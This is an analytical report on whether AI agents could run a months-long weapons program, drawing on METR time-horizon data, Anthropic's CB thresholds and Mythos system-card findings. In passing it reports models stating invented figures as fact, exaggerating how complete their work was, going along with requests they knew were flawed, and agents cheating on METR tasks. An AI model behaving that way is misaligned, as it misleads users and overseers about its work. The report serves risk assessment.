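# Can AI agents sustain a months-long weapons program? Reliability over long tasks as a limit

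## What a months-long weapons program asks of an AI agent

A weapons program is the organised work of producing a usable weapon. It includes planning, recruiting, buying, building, testing, and starting again when a test fails. Human groups have spent months or years trying to build weapons capable of mass casualties, and most of the steps depended on earlier ones. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out a task over many steps. Agents have become good at tasks that take a skilled person hours or days. On longer tasks, their errors build up, they lose track of constraints, and they recover poorly from mistakes.

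Some analysts conclude that no current agent could carry a weapons program through to its end. If they are right, that limit protects the world, though nobody designed or maintains it. The protection might not last, because an agent that cannot finish a program this year may be able to in three years. It might also be narrower than it seems, because a limit on what an agent can do alone does not stop people who run the program themselves and only ask the agent for help.

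### Terms and a ruler

A model's harness is the software around it that runs its loop of actions, stores its notes, retries failed steps and coordinates copies of it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, concluded that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete, since the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness. Claims about what current models cannot do therefore apply only to those models in the harnesses built so far.

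Coherence means keeping actions consistent with one goal, plan and set of constraints across a long run. According to Chen and colleagues, it breaks down when the agent loses track of an earlier decision, drifts from its goal, or declares a half-finished job done. Persistence is the ability to carry a program through to its end, which also requires recovering from errors and setbacks. An agent that keeps following its plan after a failed test has shown the plan won't work is coherent, but it won't finish the program.

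An agent's persistence matters only if a lack of it is the binding constraint, the obstacle that decides the outcome, so that easing any other changes little. If a group cannot obtain what it needs, a more persistent agent is almost no help.

The usual measure of how well an agent handles long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length here means the working time a skilled human needs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

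The time horizon measures human working time, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, while an agent left running for a month may have spent it on something a person would do in an afternoon. METR likens its human testers to new hires or freelancers who know little about the project and need longer than an experienced colleague would. The tasks behind METR's published horizons are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can score. Models lag on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which reports that METR's staff considered none of the new evaluations that models designed for them useful.

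Human working time can measure programs as well as tasks. At 40 hours a week, one person works about 1,000 hours in six months, and ten people work about 20,000 hours in a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, put the longest tasks the best agents could complete in November 2026 at about one work week. That is a twenty-fifth of the six-month figure and a five-hundredth of the ten-person year.

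Those ratios overstate the gap for any work a team does. METR would not call a thousand separate one-hour maths problems a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Its model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried. A weapons program contains both kinds of work. If ten people work for a year, their longest chain of dependent steps cannot exceed one person's working year, about 2,000 hours, and is probably a good deal shorter. Total hours are therefore a loose upper bound on the horizon an agent would need. But someone has to keep track of the plan for the whole period and decide which results to trust, and that work is hard to split.

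### How errors compound

The case against long agent-run programs starts with arithmetic. Suppose a program has n necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, its step accuracy. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and all n succeed with probability p^n.

A 1,000-hour program could be divided into 500 steps of two hours each. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete the whole program with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. For an agent with 99.9% accuracy per step, the probability is about 61%. Despite this difference, an observer who watched both agents do a few dozen steps would struggle to tell them apart.

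The formula also gives the maximum task length n that an agent can reach at a chosen success rate s. Solving p^n = s for n gives n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Step accuracy | Chance of completing 500 steps | Steps reachable at 50% success | Steps reachable at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 61% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 95% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, the reachable length is almost inversely proportional to the error rate. Halving the errors doubles the length, and cutting them by 90% multiplies it by ten. So although small error rates ruin long programs, small improvements in accuracy greatly extend the reachable length. By the same formula, an agent needs about 99.86% accuracy per step for even odds of completing 500 steps, and about 99.96% for an 80% chance.

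Few measurements are available to compare with those requirements in the range where the formula is most sensitive. METR does not publish a horizon at 99% reliability, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially. For longer tasks, OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026. That is far below 99%, but AI research at OpenAI is not a weapons program, and a failed attempt at a research task does not usually end the project.

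That last point concerns one of the formula's three assumptions, all of which are doubtful. The formula assumes that steps are independent, so that a failure at one carries no information about the next, but METR's data suggest they are not. METR tested an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failure there seems to depend more on the particular task than on chance at each step. In a long program, the tasks an agent always passes add no risk, however many there are, but a single necessary task that it always fails would stop the program, however often it retries.

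The formula also assumes that accuracy stays constant. In practice it could fall as the record of past work grows and the agent loses track of earlier decisions, or rise as the agent learns the project. Probably the most important assumption is that errors are never fixed, so one wrong step makes the whole project fail. Human programs would rarely finish anything if they couldn't correct their mistakes. If an agent noticed and fixed nine of every ten errors, a raw accuracy of 99% would behave like 99.9%, and the chance of completing 500 steps would rise from 0.7% to 61% with no improvement in the underlying model. The result of p^n is best treated as a baseline for building better models of how failures accumulate.

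### Who runs the program

How long an agent must stay coherent depends on how much of the work people leave to it. At one extreme, the agent directs everything. It sets the plan, arranges for any physical work it cannot do, interprets the results and decides what to do after a failure. It then has to stay coherent for the whole program.

An agent could instead manage a few people, who would do the physical work and sometimes notice when an instruction makes no sense. This would allow some of the errors that the formula treats as permanent to be corrected. The agent would still be responsible for the plan and need to stay coherent over months, but it would no longer have to get every step right by itself.

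The agent could instead advise people who run the program. They remember the goal, keep the records and resume work after setbacks. The agent then needs to stay reliable only for the longest task they give it, which might take an hour or a week. On the ruler above, this lowers the requirement from thousands of hours to tens or fewer.

No public evidence shows that an AI agent has run a months-long weapons program. For biology, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported in October 2026 that there was no public evidence that an AI agent had independently started a biological weapons project, obtained materials, conducted unsupervised experiments to create a pathogen, or released one. News coverage into November appears to contain no counterexample, in biology or outside it. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because people who run secret programs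 do not announce them, and the lack of public cases is about equally consistent with agents that would fail, safeguards that worked, and a lack of attempts.

The closest documented case involves conventional weapons, and people were in charge of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a summary of the report in *Houthis used Claude to develop missiles, test-fired rocket* (Raj, 2026), a Houthi-linked group in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers on three weapons programs. The group ran several copies of the model at once in roles like those of a small engineering team, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the first one's code. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working device. The group test-fired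 a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members were using Claude again to work out why. The people therefore supplied the persistence, in the sense used here, by returning to the task after a failure.

Anthropic's danger thresholds also assume that people are in charge. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, reports that Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview model to have likely crossed CB-1.

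The threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, concerns models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Under Anthropic's test, a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programs, could use the model to carry out a whole project that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic presented the change as a clarification.

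CB-1 measures uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, and CB-2 measures whether the model can replace an expert. Neither requires the model to keep to a plan for months. A model with a time horizon of a few days could cross both thresholds, as long as the team using it can sustain its own work.

### Four views of the limit

Some observers think agents still cannot run a weapons program because errors compound over hundreds of dependent steps, and no agent is close to accurate enough to complete them. Others expect this limit to lift within a few years, since the time horizon has been doubling every few months. More sceptical observers argue that persistence was never the main problem, because other obstacles stopped human groups that had plenty of it and would stop agents too. Others hold that agents do not need persistence, because people can supply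 it themselves and use the model only for the expertise they lack.

These positions are more compatible than their advocates tend to admit. Someone could think that errors rule out an agent-run program today, that they won't in 2029, and that neither fact matters much to a determined team with a good adviser. The main disagreement is over the binding constraint. If it is the agent's persistence, every doubling of the time horizon brings the danger measurably closer. If it is materials or hands-on skill, the time horizon could grow a hundredfold and change little. If it is the team's expertise, CB-1 and CB-2 are better warning signs than any time horizon.

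## The view that compounding errors still rule such a program out

On this view, small mistakes would compound and defeat a months-long program even if agents were good at science. Steps depend on one another, so a wrong figure from the second week becomes an input to work in the tenth. Software errors often show up within minutes, when the code crashes or fails a test, but a decision in a weapons program may not be tested in practice for months. Even then, a failed test may not show which step was wrong.

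The delay in catching errors matters more than one might expect. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right (p = 0.99) in the same 1,000-hour program of 500 two-hour steps. Suppose also that a test catches every error, but only at the end of a stretch of m steps, and that the agent must then redo the whole stretch because it cannot tell which step failed. A stretch succeeds with probability p^m, so the agent needs 1/p^m attempts at it on average.

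| Work between tests | Chance that a stretch has no errors | Average work to finish the program |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours (10 steps) | 90% | 1,110 hours |
| 100 hours (50 steps) | 61% | 1,650 hours |
| 500 hours (250 steps) | 8% | 12,300 hours |
| 1,000 hours (500 steps) | 0.7% | 152,000 hours |

The agent makes mistakes at the same rate in every row. With a test every 20 hours, mistakes add about a tenth to the work. With a single test at the end, the agent needs 76 working years on average. The calculation leaves out that people can often trace a failure to its source without starting again, which would shorten the work. It also leaves out that some errors pass every test, and that each new attempt uses up money and gives outsiders another chance to notice the program. Whether the view holds depends less on how many errors agents make than on how soon they notice them and how well they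 recover.

### What testers found in Claude Mythos 5

Much of the public evidence on those points comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the testing report it published with the model in June. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic tested whether it could help people through long, multi-step work on chemical or biological weapons, not just answer single questions. The testers generally used an earlier version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and they gave it web search and research tools.

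In the main trial, five three-person teams used the model to work out a scenario with catastrophic potential. Each team had a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. Outside specialists graded the results. In a parallel chemistry trial, ten PhD chemists worked alone, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic also ran expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model to learn what it can do. Panels from the company and from the consultancy Deloitte probed the model across the whole process, and the experts scored how much it helped and how feasible the resulting plans were.

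The five teams reported moderate to high uplift from the model on most parts of the work, but every team's plan had critical gaps when stress-tested. These gaps are limited evidence against the model, because first plans by human specialists have gaps too, and Anthropic describes no comparison teams that worked without the model. A group that finds a gap can also try to close it. The testers' reports on how the model makes and handles mistakes are more informative, because those tendencies would affect an agent's work throughout a program.

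Some of the habits would make errors more frequent as the work went on. The model lost track of constraints over long sessions and gave different estimates of the same quantity in different sessions. Over the many sessions of a months-long program, an agent could easily plan one part of the work around one figure and the next part around another. The model also occasionally made outright mistakes that Anthropic thought would be catastrophic if unchecked.

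Another fault would keep errors hidden for longer. The chemistry testers found that the model presented figures with the same confidence whether it had taken them from a source, interpolated them or invented them. They could tell the difference only by working the figures out again independently. If an agent cannot flag its own guesses, neither it nor anyone else knows which figures to check first.

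Mythos 5 also recovered poorly when reviewers pointed out its mistakes. According to Anthropic, the external red team saw it repeatedly detect a scientific flaw in a user's request and carry out the request anyway, without suggesting that the user reconsider. Catching most errors greatly improves an agent's odds of finishing a long program, but only if the agent then fixes them, which Mythos 5 sometimes failed to do.

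The model's planning made all this worse. Its timelines and designs were so optimistic that reviewers repeatedly forced it to revise or withdraw them, and it underestimated how failure rates build up in practical work. Anthropic concluded that it missed how errors compound across a program of many steps. An agent with that fault would not leave time for repeated attempts and would see little reason to run tests earlier, so it would tend to end up in the bottom rows of the table.

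In these exercises, people steered the model throughout, the output was plans on paper, and the work never lasted months. The results are therefore indirect evidence about an agent working alone, but the human involvement probably strengthens the case against one. Teams that included a trained biologist and had time to question the model still ended up with critical gaps, and an agent without such a team would have fewer chances to discover its mistakes.

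### From the faults to the CB-2 finding

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, the threshold for models that can replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons. The model's reliability faults matter here because much of a leading specialist's value is in catching mistakes that other people miss. A model has not replaced that specialist if the team still needs one to catch the model's own mistakes.

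Anthropic named weak open-ended ideation and poor strategic judgement as the most disqualifying weaknesses. The model reliably recombined and extended published knowledge, but it rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered new, and it favoured complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. Its poor strategic judgement, as Anthropic described it, included making over-optimistic plans, carrying out plans it had identified as flawed, and failing to account for how errors compound.

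Anthropic also discounted some impressive scores from short exercises because, in its experience, AI systems usually do worse in real settings than on well-specified tests. Another factor was its finding that users need scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several attempts to get a model's best scientific work. When users steered the model badly, its performance fell quickly.

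The finding does not transfer directly to an agent-run program. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, for which a lack of new ideas is a serious handicap. A group seeking a known weapon needs few new ideas, so in that case only the faults in judgement and recovery support the view that errors rule the program out. A finding that a model has not crossed CB-2 does support the view, because a model that cannot replace one specialist on a human team is unlikely to replace the whole team. A finding that a later model had crossed CB-2 would not refute the view, since the threshold does not require a model to keep to a plan for months.

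### How far the finding can bear weight

Anthropic called the finding "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and placed Mythos 5 near the border of the threshold. It judged that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Its strongest single piece of evidence in that direction came from a separate planning exercise on a defensive problem. Anthropic added new restrictions on advanced biology to Claude Fable 5, the generally released version of the same model.

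Better software around the model might also remove some of the faults. Anthropic expected improved harnesses and prompting to reduce invented citations and data, and to help the model keep track of constraints over long sessions. That seems plausible, since a harness can store a list of constraints and show it to the model at every step. Anthropic made no such prediction about poor recovery from errors or poor strategic judgement. Those faults are harder to fix with a harness, which can repeat instructions to an agent but cannot easily detect that a plan has stopped making sense.

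The small number of participants is a further problem. All five plans had critical gaps, but even if 45% of such plans were free of critical gaps, a trial of five would still find no such plan about one time in twenty. The trial therefore rules out little more than a model that produces sound plans most of the time. Some outside reviewers accept Anthropic's later conclusions about CB-2 but object that they rest on the subjective judgement of a few experts and that no independent body checks the result.

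Nobody tested the designs in a laboratory. Anthropic counted this as a further limitation, since it could not tell directly whether the designs would work. Designs that looked feasible on paper might have failed at the first practical attempt, which would make the case against an agent-run program stronger than the trial suggests. But some of the gaps that graders considered critical might have turned out not to matter, which would make the case weaker.

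The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks Anthropic relied too heavily on these weaknesses. In his reading, the evidence showed that Mythos 5 provided a good deal of uplift, and Anthropic then "moved some goalposts" by citing weaknesses in ideation and strategic judgement. He especially disputes the argument that poor strategic judgement limits what someone could get from a single exchange with the model. A group might lack only one piece of knowledge, which a model with terrible judgement could still supply. He also worries that the revised CB-2 wording covers only whether a model replaces scarce expertise, and so leaves out other ways it might help produce a novel weapon.

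These are good reasons not to treat "CB-2 not crossed" as meaning "safe". They are much weaker objections to the claim that errors rule out an agent-run program, because the group in Mowshowitz's example sets the strategy, does the work and asks the model for help with a single obstacle. The model's errors therefore have little chance to accumulate.

### Which faults persisted

Later assessments give some indication of how persistent the faults are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, so Opus 5 did not advance the frontier of capability. The company's next broad review was its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of all its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it covers the period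 to 15 July.

The Risk Report seems to have added little on reliability. Mowshowitz says its biological section repeats the evidence from Mythos 5 and rates the overall risk as low but not negligible. The report does include Anthropic's estimate that a well-resourced attempt would have a 1% to 10% chance of producing a weapon much worse than COVID-19. Mowshowitz asks whether that number shouldn't depend on how much help AI provides, which is a fair question about any fixed estimate when models are improving quickly. The report also discloses Model 2, an internal model that he describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. His account doesn't make clear whether Model 2 has the same faults.

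Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reported modest gains over Mythos 5 and again concluded that the model did not cross CB-2. It said that Mythos 5.1 had not significantly improved on the two weaknesses Anthropic had considered disqualifying in June, and it added two more. The model sometimes misrepresented the findings of published research. It was also poorly calibrated on technical matters, giving estimates without any sign of doubt and drawing up unworkable plans.

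| Fault | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses how errors compound | Yes | Yes |
| Makes over-optimistic plans | Yes, and reviewers repeatedly forced revisions | Yes, but revises them readily once challenged |
| States guesses as if they were facts | Yes | Yes |
| Neglects constraints | Loses track of them over long sessions | Makes plans that leave out constraints the user specified |
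| Misuses sources | Invents citations and data | Almost never invents citations, but sometimes misreports findings |
| Gives different estimates in different sessions | Yes | Not reported |
| Goes along with flawed requests | Yes, even after noticing the flaw | Tends to extend the user's framing, though some testers saw it push back on weak ideas |

Some of this is progress, because an agent that revises a bad plan when someone objects is easier to keep on course than one that recovers poorly. But a person still has to object. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while those who didn't tended to carry the errors forward. An agent running a program alone would tend to do the same unless it could challenge its own recommendations.

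The change in how the model handles sources is less encouraging than it looks. Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, but only someone who knows the field is likely to notice that a real paper does not support the claim it is cited for. Mythos 5.1 may well make fewer sourcing errors than its predecessor, but those that remain take longer to find, and in the calculation above a longer delay can easily outweigh a lower error rate.

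Anthropic's evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 follows constraints is mixed. In broad tests of behaviour, the model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. In the scientific red-teaming, it still produced plans that ignored limits on space and staff. Harnesses and prompting helped somewhat with the disqualifying weaknesses, as Anthropic had predicted in June for a few of them, but the gaps in ideation and knowledge remained even when testers kept trying.

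The red-teamers again used a version that had not been trained to refuse, and Anthropic suspects that some of the faults are more pronounced in that version. But it saw similar faults in the released model, and using the other version for testing lowered its confidence only modestly. Its own staff reported related problems in ordinary research and engineering work, where Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. These habits are therefore not limited to biology or to the version the red-teamers used.

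The expert panels were no more reassuring than in June. Anthropic asked its red-teamers to score the model's help from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). None of them gave it a 4. Of the three chemists, two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0. Their scores varied so much that the result could depend more on which chemists were asked than on which model they scored.

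*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the CB-2 evaluations as having drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks". It attributes the drift to models repeatedly reaching the top of the formal tests, so that the decision depends on expert impressions. Those impressions should not be dismissed for that reason, because the faults that matter most here, such as misplaced confidence over a long plan, are hard to score automatically, and different testers reported several of the same ones in June and September. But the two cards are less than three months apart and the gains between the models were modest, so a larger improvement might still remove these faults.

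One automated result is evidence against this view. Anthropic gave models eight reports from an earlier model's attempts at a computer-scored design problem, with their scores, and asked them to do better. Previous models had improved on most measures but little or not at all on one, while Mythos 5.1 improved on all of them. It can evidently learn from past attempts when someone supplies a reliable score for each. The case for compounding errors is strongest where such scores arrive only after months of work.

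## The view that the limit will lift within a few years

People who expect the limit to lift can accept all the test results for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which show what two models could not do in the middle of 2026. They argue that the length of task agents can complete has grown exponentially for years, so that agents of late 2026 can do work far beyond the best agents of early 2025. If that growth continues, agents' inability to run a months-long program is temporary, and it is more useful to estimate when it will end.

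The way errors compound supports this view as well as the opposite one. At the recent pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, which is roughly what an agent would gain by cutting its error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%. That cut would take it from almost certainly failing a 500-step program to probably completing it, and tests of the agent at the start of the year would give little reason to expect the change. METR expects horizons at very high success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown similarly, but it has not measured horizons at those higher rates.

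A great deal therefore depends on the trend, and most of the evidence for the trend comes from METR.

### How attempts become a horizon

METR begins by timing how long people take to do its tasks. The suite it released in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Contractors, who average about five years of relevant experience, attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians who reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that a typical task gets about four attempts. METR averages the times using a geometric mean, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

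METR then puts the model in a harness, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Staff look for runs in which the agent passed by cheating, and rescore them where necessary.

The last step is to fit a curve to the agent's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter. On this curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours would have a 23% chance of completing a 40-hour task.

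METR's six runs per task provide less information than six independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A rising time horizon therefore probably reflects whole tasks moving from "nearly always fails" to "nearly always succeeds" more than better luck on each attempt. A long program would need this kind of progress because retries can't substitute for it.

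### From one hour to a work week

METR's published estimates for some of the leading models since early 2025 are as follows.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
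| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four estimates date from January 2026. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

METR first found in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the new suite, the doubling time for the whole period was nearly the same, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR also found that an exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It considers an S-shaped curve, which would level off at some maximum, a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But the record to date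 can't rule out a ceiling, whether at two weeks or two years, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. METR notes that small differences in the data can then produce very different estimates of where the curve would flatten.

By May 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

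With its update of 20 November 2026, METR tried to measure beyond that point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present it as evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research, and note in the rest of the title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks, and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Models still do worse on work that calls for judgement, but the trend has apparently continued on tasks a computer can score. According to The Information, as relayed by Faisal, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

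Both figures are second-hand and rounded, but they agree with the older series. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled 5.3 times in the roughly 18 months between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about once every three and a half months. At the reported pace, the horizon would grow from a work week to 1,000 hours in about 17 months.

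Forecasters have tended to expect less. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this forecast already felt much too conservative. A November result of one work week, or 40 hours, would fall at about the 80th percentile of her January forecast, with a month of the year left.

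### How far off the measurements could be

The intervals in the table are wide. The one for Opus 4.6 extends from a horizon no longer than Opus 4.5's to one of more than a week, because there are too few tasks that the model fails. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. He quotes David Rein of METR, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

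The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most here. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The even longer tasks added in November probably have the same problem, because timing several professionals on a task of a week or more is slow and expensive.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to the January suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% from the two hours and 17 minutes first published, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 was 89 days with the new suite, compared with 109 with the old one. METR attributes the changed estimates mainly to the different mix of tasks, but it also re-estimated fewer models, so the two trends are not based on quite the same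 set.

The measured horizon also depends on how cheating is counted. If reviewers decided that a fifth of an agent's successes, at every task length, were cheats, its 50% horizon would move to the length at which its original success rate was 62.5%. For the agent described above, with horizons of ten hours at 50% and two hours at 80%, the 50% horizon would fall from ten hours to five and a half. The lower figure isn't obviously better, since an agent that found a shortcut might have done the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Cheating that became more common with each new model would be a bigger concern, because counting it as success would make the trend too steep.

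People who believe in the trend have a good reply to most of these objections. When growth is exponential, an error in the measured horizon shifts the forecast date only modestly. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 20% correction of March 2026 equals about five weeks of growth, and the cheating example equals about three months. Even the whole interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans only 13 months of growth. If METR's figures are ten times too high, each milestone should arrive about a year late. Doubts about the size of the horizon therefore do little to show that the limit will last. A critic would need a reason to think that the growth will stop, or that the horizon stops meaning the same thing as tasks get longer.

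### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian give some support to the second of those doubts. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models using item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, which estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every candidate together. They fitted a flexible curve between difficulty and the logarithm of human time instead of a straight line.

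The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For AI models, tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder than those that take a few minutes. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results on tasks held out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures.

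GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about five or six minutes, so METR's 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 includes growth across the flat stretch, where horizons lengthen with little gain in ability. Part of the apparent speed-up after 2023 probably came from that. But every model in the table above has a horizon of an hour or more, which is past the flat stretch, and the growth from one hour to a work week alone gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of each model's ability directly, without converting them to human time, the points were almost identical to METR's after rescaling, so the steady growth does not seem to depend on the choice of unit.

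Their warning about longer tasks matters more here. The data they used stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the relationship should stay straight beyond that. It might become flat again, or unusually steep. A months-long program lies entirely beyond the 30-hour limit. If difficulty rises steeply somewhere between a week and six months, perhaps because work of that length forces an agent to abandon its first plan and shorter work rarely does, the horizon would stall there even if models kept improving at the same rate. If difficulty is flat in that range, because an agent that can keep good notes and recover from mistakes for a week needs little more to do so for months, the horizon could go from weeks to months in one or two releases.

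Forecasters have long disagreed about this. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used to base its model mainly on METR's horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called that method serviceable but said it had "huge weaknesses". One is that people strongly disagree about how much faster than exponentially, if at all, the horizon should grow as the effective computing power behind models increases, and different answers can lead to vastly different forecasts. Another is that nobody knows what horizon an AI system would need to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The same difficulty applies to replacing the people who run a weapons program.

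### Faster progress inside Anthropic

The best reason to expect growth to continue is evidence from inside an AI company. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to Mowshowitz (thezvi), who quotes it at length, METR had access to test scores for internal models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that the scores covered three internal models better than any the public had seen. METR's time-horizon chart tracks only public models, so it lags behind what the companies already have.

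METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends on how METR estimated the difficulty of the test questions, and other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

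METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but in METR's view they could not explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it called this guess highly uncertain. If that is roughly right, better models are helping to produce the next ones sooner, which could keep the trend going. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

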